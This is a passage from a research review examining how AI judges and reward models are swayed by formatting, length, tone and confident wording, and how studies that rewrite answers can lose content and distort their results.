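| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 63.2% | 44.6% |
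| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| GRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 70.1% | 50.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 67.0% | 52.5% |

Wrong labels at the rate in the example could not explain scores of 20% to 23%, because random guessing would still score 50%. The two models with those scores must usually pick the longer answer. That conclusion might not hold if the votes were much noisier or if the shorter answer were rarely better in the pool. A matching set of pairs in which people chose the longer answer would show how much accuracy each model gains when length and the label agree.

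The models also rank very differently across the tests, so the tests clearly don't all measure the same general resistance to style. The Skywork model has the highest score on JudgeBiasBench and the second lowest on Arena-StyleConflict, while InternLM2 has the lowest on JudgeBiasBench and the highest on Arena-StyleConflict.

### Can formatting carry a wrong answer?

Arena-StyleConflict has the lowest scores but is the weakest evidence that AI judges prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one. Nobody checked whether its answers were true, and someone may choose the shorter of two correct answers because it takes less time to read. LLMBar has much more reliable labels, but its worse answers are appealing because of a mixture of detail, tone and layout.

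JudgeBiasBench comes closer to isolating the effect of formatting. In its beauty test, both edits worked against the better answer, yet the prompted judges other than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B changed only 12% to 22% of their correct verdicts. The reward models were more easily swayed, changing up to 50%. Here too, "worse" means less preferred by people, so these rates do not directly measure how often formatting hides a factual mistake.

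RM-Bench includes mistakes that have been checked. On its Hard pairs, the five reward models in the last table averaged 85% accuracy in safety, where the two answers differ obviously, but only 26% in chat, where the wrong answer contains an inserted factual error. Length contributes to the low chat score, but the result still shows that richer presentation can lead these models to choose a wrong answer when the error is small.

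## Experiments on register: polished, technical and promotional wording

A writer can make an answer sound more confident, technical or promotional without changing its points or layout. The first experiments on register used clumsy rather than polished wording, to test whether judges penalize poor language more than false statements.

### Wrong facts against bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance* (not the EmoPrefer audit of the same name), had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, and some had minor or major factual errors. Others were factually sound but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not made the intended mistakes.

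Every kind of answer met every other kind on every question, in both orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and crowd workers judged them all, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

and a tie counts as half a win.

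| Answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Correct, but short | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 | 1041 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |

GPT-4 rated answers with major factual errors 90 points above ungrammatical ones, which gives the factually wrong answer an expected score of 63%. One factually wrong answer, on how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Claude-1 also rated the factually wrong answers higher. The experts rated the ungrammatical answers higher, and their ratings give the ungrammatical answer an expected score of 78%. Their sample was small, but the gap is large.

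GPT-4 had detected many of the factual errors. When Wu and Aji asked it to judge accuracy alone, it rated the ungrammatical answers at 1018 and those with major factual errors at 794. The language mistakes must therefore have outweighed, in GPT-4's overall verdict, factual errors that it could recognise. This is closer to what Zhou and colleagues call bias than to what they call error.

However, GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer from scratch instead of rewriting a single answer, so the content was not held constant. The ungrammatical answer about stress, for example, gives somewhat different advice from the grammatical one. Grammar is also partly a matter of quality, because it can affect how easily a reader understands an answer.

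### Sarcasm against wrong facts

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024, presented at ICLR in 2025), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues took the finished answers of one fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, made the same kind of change to all of them, and measured how much of its Arena-Hard-Auto score the model lost. Arena-Hard-Auto is a set of 500 prompts on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and also rewrote them, except for the factual errors, which the researchers inserted themselves.

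| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary ("bland") | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges penalize unconventional style far more than factual errors, but the changes they compared were very unequal in size. In their published example, the error reverses one line of a long plan for a chatbot and leaves the rest correct. The sarcasm runs through the whole answer, because the rewriting prompt called for a tone as rude and jeering as possible and included the line "Try to annoy the reader". The judge's instructions also called for a friendly tone, so the judge was partly following them when it marked down sarcasm. The bland rewrite, a much milder change of wording, lowered scores less than the error did.

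The 63% loss for shortening is more surprising, since the judge had instructions to treat conciseness as a criterion and not to favour longer answers. But the rewriting prompt called for removing helpful tips and code comments, so the short answers had lost some content.

Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to compare the answers on five criteria as well as overall. They then correlated the score on each criterion with the overall score to see what drove the verdict.

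| Criterion | Average correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

An almost perfect correlation doesn't show that style decided the verdict, because each judge gave all its ratings in one reply, and a judge that favors an answer overall may rate everything about it highly. The researchers' factor analysis, which looks for common sources of variation behind several ratings, supports this explanation. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the ratings for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one shared factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81.

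To make another model's answers look scholarly, the team inserted citations into them, but the score fell by about half. GPT-4o-mini's output often described the citations as unnecessary.

### Research ideas in fifteen versions

Systems that generate research ideas in bulk often rely on AI judges to decide which ones deserve further work. A judge that falls for grand language could therefore waste a laboratory's time. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, published in August, built a test set called SciStyleBench to measure this risk. They drew 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences, in fields from computer science to economics, and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce the variants. Each idea has 15 versions:

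| Group | Version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Original | Nothing |
| | Paraphrase | Wording only |
| | Plain | Rhetoric removed |
| Style | Verbose | Longer, more detailed description |
| | Grand | Broad, visionary framing |
| | Overconfident | Claims stated with more certainty |
| | Novelty | More emphasis on being new |
| | Application | More emphasis on practical value |
| Substance | Hollow | Support removed, persuasive wording kept |
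| | Flawed | Logical weaknesses added |
| | Enriched | Substantive information added |
| Mixed | Deceptive hollow | Hollow, with grand and novelty wording |
| | Confident flaw | Flawed, with overconfident wording |
| | Verbose enriched | Enriched, with verbose wording |
| | Ultimate hype | Grand, novelty and application wording together |

The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. They did this first with no literature, then with a fixed collection of papers from the idea's field, and finally with 50 papers retrieved for that idea. They saw only the papers' titles and abstracts. All versions of an idea came with the same papers in the same order, so the choice of literature couldn't favour one version.

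Ji and colleagues calculate three measures from the scores:

- The Style Bias Index is the average size of the score change that goes with a change of style. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance scores higher. The pairs are enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain wording outscores a weak idea in persuasive wording.

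Across four general-purpose judges and all three levels of literature, the averages were 0.566 for style bias, 50.4% for recognising substance and 55.4% for adversarial wins. Those averages cover very different judges:

| Judge | Literature | Style bias | Substance recognised | Adversarial wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| | Retrieved | 0.660 | 84% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |
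| | Retrieved | 0.165 | 11% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| | Retrieved | 0.265 | 42% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| | Retrieved | 0.202 | 40% | 42% |

Leaving out Llama raises the average for substance from 50% to 62% and for adversarial wins from 55% to 70%. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, does best on both, although it has a higher style bias than the larger Qwen model.

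Both rates count a tie as a failure, so 50.4% doesn't necessarily mean the judge was guessing. A judge that gave equal scores to half the pairs and got all the others right would also score 50%. The 55.4% doesn't mean that the weak, well-packaged idea won the other 44.6% of the time either, because some of those pairs may have been ties, which Ji and colleagues don't report.

The rates are also less precise than they look. Each is a whole percentage, and the printed "standard errors" equal p(1 − p)/100, where p is the rate. This is the variance of a rate based on 100 pairs, so each rate seems to come from 100 pairs. The actual standard error is the square root of the variance, about 5 percentage points for a rate near 50%, which means that a difference of a few points between judges means little.

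### Which wording moved the scores, and whether literature helped

Ji and colleagues don't give separate scores for the five styles, so we can't tell whether grand language had more effect than overconfidence. They do report the average shift in rank for each group, which was 1.9 places for changes in rhetoric and framing, 2.9 for changes in substance or logic, and 3.7 for the mixed versions. A large shift is partly justified in the mixed group, because three of its four versions also change the substance.

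Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points, followed by feasibility at 0.702. If these figures are averages over the same scores as the overall 0.566, the other three criteria changed by about 0.31 on average. Those three include novelty and significance, which promotional wording might seem most likely to inflate. A fair judge has more reason to react to wording when scoring clarity than when scoring the other criteria, since a verbose version may really be less clear.

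Retrieved literature cut the four judges' average style bias from 0.73 to 0.32, but it also cut their recognition of substance from 54% to 44%. Most of the drop in style bias came from Llama. DeepSeek-V3.2's style bias fell by more than half, but it became much worse at telling strong ideas from weak ones, which suggests that the literature made its scores more alike rather than fairer. The fixed collections changed the averages less, to a style bias of 0.64 and substance recognition of 53%.

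An extreme case was OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to review scientific papers. With the fixed collections, its style bias was only 0.078, but it scored 0% on both of the other measures. Ji and colleagues recognise the problem and insist on reading the three measures together. (They also trained an add-on for judges, SciStyleExtractor, which a later section covers.)

### What the style-bias formula counts

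For each idea and criterion, the Style Bias Index compares the styled version's lead over the plain version with the paraphrase's lead over it. If s, p and l are the scores of the styled, paraphrased and plain versions, the formula averages

|(s − l) − (p − l)| = |s − p|

The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between a styled version's score and a paraphrase's score. A judge that gives every idea the same score gets zero, the best possible value.

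Taking absolute values also means that random variation adds to the index. Suppose a judge has no interest in style, but its scores vary randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the average absolute gap between two scores for equally good texts is

2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

With σ = 0.5, this style-blind judge would have a Style Bias Index of 0.56, almost exactly the average of 0.566 that Ji and colleagues report. They give no figures for repeated scoring, so we can't tell how much of their average comes from style and how much from noise. Scoring the same paraphrase twice would supply a baseline.

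The absolute value also hides the direction of the effect. A judge that adds half a point for grand language gets the same index as one that subtracts half a point for it. Because the paper does not state the range of the scoring scale, it's hard to tell whether half a point is a large effect.

Ji and colleagues also ranked all 600 ideas and checked which ones entered or left the top of the list when the style changed. The rate of change was 4.6% for the top 5 and 15.9% for the top 30. This measure is closer to what matters in practice, but random variation would also move ideas across the cutoff.

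### Confident and hesitant papers

An October 2026 experiment on peer review handles random variation better. In *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-Based Peer Review*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. Two versions had features that linguists associate with native or non-native academic English, such as a wider or narrower vocabulary. The other two expressed high or low confidence. All four versions had to be grammatical, including the non-native one.

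The confidence versions differ mainly in hedges and boosters. Hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", weaken a writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly", strengthen it. For example, a task described as "challenging" in the original "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the hesitant one.

Six models reviewed the versions one at a time and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10. To measure random variation, the researchers also had each model review ten papers ten times. The last column below shows the gap between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of those repeated scores.

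| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Tie | Average gap | Gap / repeat deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 0.22 | 0.2 |

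All six AI judges preferred the confident version, and each of these results is unlikely to be due to chance. None significantly preferred native or non-native writing, and the average scores for the two differed by at most 0.1 points. When the two features conflicted, confidence mattered more. In a smaller test with 126 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the non-native but confident version higher in 24% of cases and the native but hesitant version higher in 4%.

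Vasu and colleagues tested whether the reviewers showed no preference for native writing because they couldn't tell the versions apart. They told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style, and GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. It could therefore detect the difference but normally gave it little weight.

These results also show a problem with an absolute measure like SciStyleBench's, which ignores the direction of score differences. Gemini's scores differed by an average of 1.20 points between the native and non-native versions and 1.23 between the confident and hesitant versions, so on that measure the two kinds of wording appear to matter about equally. Gemini's preference for confidence is visible only in the direction of the differences. Gemini's repeated scores also had a standard deviation of 1.24, enough to produce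 absolute gaps of this size even if style had no effect.

A preference for confident wording can change whether a paper is accepted. With the acceptance threshold at 4.5, Claude accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hesitant version of 2.8%. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, because they scored nearly everything well above the threshold. Of the three models that the team compared with human reviewers, Claude agreed with them most, with an agreement score of 0.882, against 0.835 between one human reviewer and the others. So a model can agree closely with people and still react strongly to wording.

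Vasu and colleagues describe their result as a reward for confident rhetoric, but it looks more like a penalty for hedging. The hesitant versions are much further from normal writing:

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Hesitant | 13.6 | 0.7 |

All six reviewers scored the hesitant version below the original paper, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version significantly above it. Claude and Gemini scored it below. (The rewriting prompts removed mentions of appendices, which the originals presumably kept, so style may not be the only difference there.)

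Further edits to the rewrites support the same conclusion. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered scores from all three reviewers tested (GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini). Removing boosters from that version significantly affected only Claude's scores. Adding boosters to the hesitant version also lowered scores from all three, perhaps because "clearly" and "may" read awkwardly together.

All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence. Some penalty for hedging could be reasonable, because authors who write that a method "appears" to work may have less evidence than authors who write that it works, and a reviewer who can't repeat the experiments may use the wording as a clue. The models' marks are consistent with that inference, but it was mistaken here if the rewriting left the strength of the claims unchanged.

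### Jargon and agreeable wording

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested technical wording the same way they tested structure, by comparing two rewrites of each answer. GPT-4o wrote one for a technically proficient audience and the other in simple language. In the paper's example, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

The four reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time on average, while the human majority chose it only 20.9% of the time. The models therefore had little preference either way about jargon, which most readers disliked. If the models' choices had been independent of the readers' at those rates, the two would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the models' choices were almost useless for predicting which version readers wanted.

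The training data may help explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human labellers had preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Unlike the rewrites, those answers also differed in substance, and an answer with technical terms may often have come from a more accurate model.

Agreeable wording made a bigger difference for prompted judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and made one answer more validating than the other. Prompted judges chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Reward models chose it at close to the human rate.

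### How register compares with markdown

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison by having the same four reward models judge both kinds of rewrite. The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the jargon answer 47.5% of the time. In *From Lists to Emojis*, nearly all the judges preferred bold text, but they split over an affirmative tone, with three clearly for it and three clearly against. Both studies found a stronger and more consistent preference for formatting than for the register they tested. Neither tested overconfident or promotional wording.

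The other results do not share a scale with the markdown experiments. Wu and Aji's ratings depend on which other answers were in the pool, Feuer and colleagues report a share of a win rate, and SciStyleBench gives unsigned points. The peer-review results do allow a signed score like Soumik's, which is the share of wins for one version minus the share for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores +0.34, half of Claude Sonnet 4's +0.68 for markdown, but the difference could come entirely from the method. Soumik's judges saw two short answers side by side, while the peer reviewers scored whole papers separately in whole numbers, which produces many more ties.

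The consistency of these effects across judges is easier to compare than their size, and it depends on the register. All six peer reviewers marked down heavy hedging, which is at least as consistent as the preference for bold text, but they had no clear preference between native and non-native writing. A judge's reaction to one kind of wording therefore does not reliably predict its reaction to another.

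## Whether the rewritten answers keep their substance

Every experiment that restyles answers relies on the assumption that their substance stays the same. If removing the markdown also removes an explanation, a judge that prefers the original may be right. Readers can check this for RM-Bench, because Liu and colleagues published the average length of each version of its answers, along with several examples.

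### What RM-Bench's plain answers leave out

GPT-4o produced the plain versions by rewriting the markdown ones. The researchers checked the original answers, but the paper describes no separate check of the rewrites. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads.

| Domain | Correct: markdown | Correct: plain | Change | Wrong: markdown | Wrong: plain | Change |
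|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 385 | 172 | −55% | 438 | 183 | −58% |
| Mathematics | 720 | 500 | −31% | 720 | 504 | −30% |
| Chat | 423 | 351 | −17% | 489 | 406 | −17% |
| Code | 664 | 628 | −5% | 658 | 623 | −5% |

Header signs, asterisks and list marks account for some of the missing tokens. They might account for nearly all of them in code, but they can't in safety, where more than half of the text is gone.

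In the chat example, about Schrödinger's cat, the correct markdown answer has 112 words and 11 formatting marks, while the plain one has 51 words. The markdown answer describes the sealed box, radioactive atom, Geiger counter, hammer and poison, and gives the 50% chance that the atom decays and the cat dies. The plain answer omits all of this and says that the cat is both alive and dead until observed, and that the experiment is "metaphorical and not real". Someone who asked what happened to the cat could reasonably prefer the longer answer even without its formatting.

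The code example keeps much more of its substance. Both long versions explain the same four steps, and the plain program loses only its comments. But the concise version of the wrong answer drops a false claim about how Python rounds halves. The program still has the bug, but the error is harder to spot without that claim, which the longer versions include.

One of the two safety examples is about attacking a base in the video game Battlefield 3. Its plain answer keeps all the advice and has about as many words as the markdown one. The other is a refusal to help someone get past a bank's security. It loses its tips on passwords and two-factor authentication and gains a sentence about respecting the law. The mathematics example keeps its final answer but loses the reason why only one angle needs checking. (Other steps seem to be missing too, though the paper may have shortened that example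 for printing.)

These are single cases, and the chat example is far shorter than the average chat answer. They show what kind of content a rewrite can lose, but not how much is usually lost.

In chat, the wrong answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones in both detailed styles, although concise answers average 40 tokens whether correct or wrong. A judge that favors length will therefore lose points even on chat's Normal pairs, where the styles are supposed to match. The examples in the prompt for inserting errors are all single sentences, so GPT-4o may have put the error into a short answer first and then expanded it, although the paper describes the opposite order.

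### Which RM-Bench results survive

A reward model that prefers a markdown answer about "quantum entanglement" to a plain one that correctly says "superposition" has missed the error or given it too little weight, even though the wrong answer offers more information. That extra information could also explain the preference, so the result doesn't show that the markdown was responsible.

Lost content is unlikely to explain most of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy. The 2024 Skywork reward model has a 45-point gap in code, where the plain answers are only 5% shorter than the markdown ones and the concise answers only 24% shorter. In safety, the correct answers average 25 tokens in the concise version and 385 in the markdown version, yet the gap is only 7 points on harmless prompts and 2 on harmful ones. The gap evidently depends far more on how easily a judge can see the error than on how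 much text the rewriting removed.

Normal accuracy is also fairly reliable, apart from the length mismatch in chat, because both answers went through the same rewriting. The conclusion about markdown is the weakest. In safety and mathematics, judges may prefer the markdown version because the plain one is missing text. Code is the fairest domain for testing markdown, but its published Hard score mixes the effect of markdown with that of detail.

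### Rewriting twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a partial remedy called double rewriting, which comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024). It compares an answer's first rewrite with a second rewrite that reverses the change, so side effects of rewriting appear in both and tend to cancel.

Suppose a plain answer contains typos, and the rewriting model always fixes typos, whatever its instructions. Suppose also that a reward model scores the answer 0.5 points higher when markdown is added and 0.8 points higher when the typos are fixed.

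| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original: plain, with typos | 4.0 |
| Ideal comparison: markdown, with the same typos | 4.5 |
| First rewrite: markdown, no typos | 5.3 |
| Second rewrite: plain again, no typos | 4.8 |

Nobody has the ideal version, so its score is unknown. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.3, which includes the effect of the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives 5.3 − 4.8 = 0.5, the true effect of markdown. If an answer starts out in markdown, the second rewrite is the one with markdown, so the subtraction is reversed. RATE averages these differences over many answers.

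The method assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, and that they add to the score without interacting with the style or the content. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the average is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

The researchers also tested RATE on a feature that should have about zero effect on the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it had no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate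 drifted further from zero, but RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The correction can be large with ordinary answers too. GPT-4o lengthened a short, untidy answer about solid-state drives and then shortened it again. The original scored 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the final version 0.163. Lengthening appeared to add 0.040 points, but nearly three-quarters of that gain remained in the final version, probably because it kept the tidier layout and some new explanation. Over many answers, RATE gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did.

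Side effects like RM-Bench's missing explanations can violate the first assumption, because removing markdown cuts text and adding markdown may not. If the second rewrite in the table also dropped an explanation that added 0.6 to its score, it would score 4.2, and RATE would estimate the effect of markdown as 1.1.

It matters which version of the answer came first. Suppose instead that a markdown answer scores 5.0 and its plain rewrite, which loses the same explanation along with the markdown, scores 3.9. Putting the markdown back raises the score to 4.4, again a difference of 0.5, because the explanation is still missing. RM-Bench's answers start out in markdown, so it would be useful to also have a model put the markdown back into the plain versions, as long as it didn't supply the missing explanations from its own knowledge.

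The two instructions behind Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon pairs were not simple opposites, because making a text easy for non-experts to understand may call for extra explanation. Readers who preferred the simpler version may have liked that explanation as well as the plain vocabulary.

Rewriting can also fail completely. Reber and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, and in another case turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". They acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a rewrite's quality, so someone still has to read the rewrites.

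### Adding a single bullet

A much smaller change, adding a markdown bullet, avoids the problem of lost content. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, gave judges two copies of the same correct answer, identical except for a bullet in front of one, and asked which was more faithful to a source. The table shows how often each judge chose the one with the bullet.

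| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek tended to reject the bulleted version of very short answers and choose it for long ones. GLM's preference for the bullet weakened as answers got longer, and Gemini almost never chose it. Ballı concludes that the bullet's effect depends on the length of the text it is attached to. That seems plausible, because a bullet changes how a two-word answer looks more than how a paragraph looks, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek and GLM moved in opposite directions.

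The test also showed the answers in a fixed order, presumably with the plain version first, and the judges had to reply A or B. A judge that always picked the first answer would then score 0.00, as Gemini did on long answers, and one that always picked the second would score 1.00. Length might therefore have changed the effect of the order rather than the effect of the bullet.

The groups also differed in more than length. The long Turkish answers came from Gemini, while the short ones were mostly DeepSeek answers that a programming fault had cut off. Shortening the same answers to several lengths and showing each pair in both orders would separate these explanations.

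### How a fault produced a false result

Ballı's paper is mainly about that fault. The study needed both correct and false answers, and DeepSeek wrote them for the first Turkish set. The program mistakenly applied the judges' five-token limit to these answers too, which left enough room for "A" or "B" but not for a full answer. Of the supposedly false answers, 81% were the beginning of a conversational opening such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments.

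When Ballı fixed the limit, GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's answers rose from 61% in the smaller controlled set to 100%. Before the fix, GLM had picked the correct answer 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap remained when Ballı increased the number of items from 50 to 500, but disappeared when Gemini wrote the answers, which seemed to reveal an interaction between writer and judge.

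Ballı calls this "disappearance" because none of the effect remained. The bullet results are an example of "distortion", meaning that the preference may be real but the measurement depended on the faulty texts. For instance, the answers in both the Turkish and English sets averaged about two words, yet their similar style scores had suggested that language made no difference.

Ballı stresses that only reading the texts exposed the fault. The difference in length was already a sign of it, since a count had shown that DeepSeek's false answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45. But this difference was easy to misinterpret without reading the answers, and Ballı had taken it as part of the explanation for GLM's errors.

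The proposed protocol has three steps, to carry out for each writing model, language and prompt before calculating any results:

1. Read 15 to 20 of the generated texts in full.
2. Report their average length.
3. Report how many are copies, conversational openings or fragments of fewer than three words. If the share is 10% or more, fix the problem or leave that group out.

The sample size comes from a formula. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the number needed to find at least one with probability C is

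n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A 99% chance of finding at least one faulty text takes a sample of 13 texts when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. Reading 20 texts will therefore probably catch a widespread fault, but if none of them is faulty, the faulty share could still be up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

Ballı derived these thresholds from one fault in one study and did not apply the protocol to the English answers, which came from an existing dataset. For restyled answers, the protocol also needs someone to read each answer alongside the original. The plain answer about Schrödinger's cat is fluent and reads as complete, so a reader without the original could not tell that the description of the experiment is missing.

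### Ways to check a rewrite

Rewriting two answers can change their content without changing which one is better. If both lose a third of their explanation, for example, the correct one may still be better. The label in a style-opposed pair stays correct as long as the ranking is unchanged, but a content-equal pair is valid only if the rewrite preserves the content. The available checks differ in whether they can establish that a rewrite preserved the ranking or the content.

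| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Whether meaning and detail survived | Small omissions, especially in long answers |
| Stronger model as a filter | Whether that model still prefers the better answer | Losses on both sides, and its own biases |
| Unit tests or known answers | Whether each answer is still right or wrong | Missing or added explanation |
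| Mechanical removal of marks | That every word survived | Damage to readability |

Human checks are the most direct, but people often disagree about what counts as the same meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers compared 282 rewritten claims with the originals and judged 81.8% of them consistent. Agreement between the researchers was low, with a kappa of 0.25. Two people approving claims at that rate would agree about 70% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 means they agreed about 78% of the time.

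What raters are asked also matters. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students rated 500 answers that a model had made wordier or more emotional against the originals, on scales that included factual consistency. The study reports how many ratings indicated that the edit had made the answer worse. When a test adds style to the worse answer, the greater danger is that the edit improves it, so ratings above "equivalent" deserve the same attention.

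Using a stronger model as a filter is cheaper, but it can remove the pairs that a test of bias needs, as may have happened in JudgeBiasBench. Suppose that a model rewrites 100 pairs and accidentally makes the worse answer better in 10 of them. The filter drops those 10, but formatting also misleads it into dropping 20 of the 90 sound pairs, which leaves 70. Now suppose that two judges are equally biased, each misled by formatting on 20 of the 90 sound pairs, an error rate of 22%. After filtering, the measured error rate falls to zero for a judge misled by the same 20 pairs as the filter, and rises to 29% for a judge misled by 20 different pairs.

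Zhou and colleagues tested whether the choice of checker mattered in their separate training data, where GPT-4o both wrote the biased answers and checked them. GPT-4o rejected 11.9% of its own answers. Qwen3-235B, a checker from another model family, agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of cases. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of checker made little difference, but a checker that accepted every answer would have agreed with GPT-4o on 88.1%. If Qwen accepted about as many answers as GPT-4o did, the kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be only about 0.2, so another checker might have kept a rather different set of answers.

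Questions with known answers avoid this problem because checking them doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a model rewrite wrong mathematics solutions in textbook format, with instructions to keep the steps and final answer and not to fix errors. A program can confirm that the final answer is still wrong, but it can't determine whether the new step labels have made the reasoning clearer. Most chat questions also have no single correct answer to check.

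The surest way to remove markdown without changing the words is to delete the marks with a script and compare the remaining text with the original. Hash signs mark headers in markdown but comments in Python, so deleting all of them would break many Python programs. A table without its lines is hard to read, and a header without its mark may run into the next sentence. A judge might then prefer the markdown version because the stripped one is awkward. This method doesn't work for register, which has no marks to delete.

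RM-Bench could include a version of each markdown answer with only the markdown marks mechanically removed, alongside GPT-4o's plain version. Comparing the markdown answer with the stripped one would show the effect of the marks, including any help they give the reader. Comparing the stripped answer with GPT-4o's plain version would show how much of the judge's preference came from text that GPT-4o removed or changed.

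## What happens when the judge is changed

The experiments described so far changed the answers but kept the judge the same. Researchers have also changed the judge's instructions, training data or internal workings, then tested it on the same pairs. If a change weakens the judge's preference for rich presentation without reducing its ability to spot mistakes, the preference and that ability must be at least partly separate.

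On RM-Bench, a judge that stops rewarding presentation should gain accuracy on Hard pairs and lose some on Easy ones, where style used to help it. A fall in Normal accuracy is more worrying, because it means the judge has become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If Hard accuracy rises above Easy accuracy, the judge now prefers plain answers, as SOLAR does.

### Asking the judge to reason first

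In his content-equal test, Soumik also tried a prompt that required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The preference for markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. With a score of 0.60, markdown still wins 80% of the pairs if the judge declares no ties.

Each score comes from 100 verdicts, so the difference between two scores has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Using the same pairs for both prompts should narrow that margin, but the drops are still not much larger than chance could produce.

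Reasoning also changed how the judges reacted to length. When a short answer was paired with an expanded one, GPT-4o went from no real preference (−0.04) to favoring the longer answer (+0.26), and Claude went from −0.12 to +0.06. Reasoning may help a judge see that two differently formatted answers have the same content, but it can also give the judge reasons to prefer extra detail.

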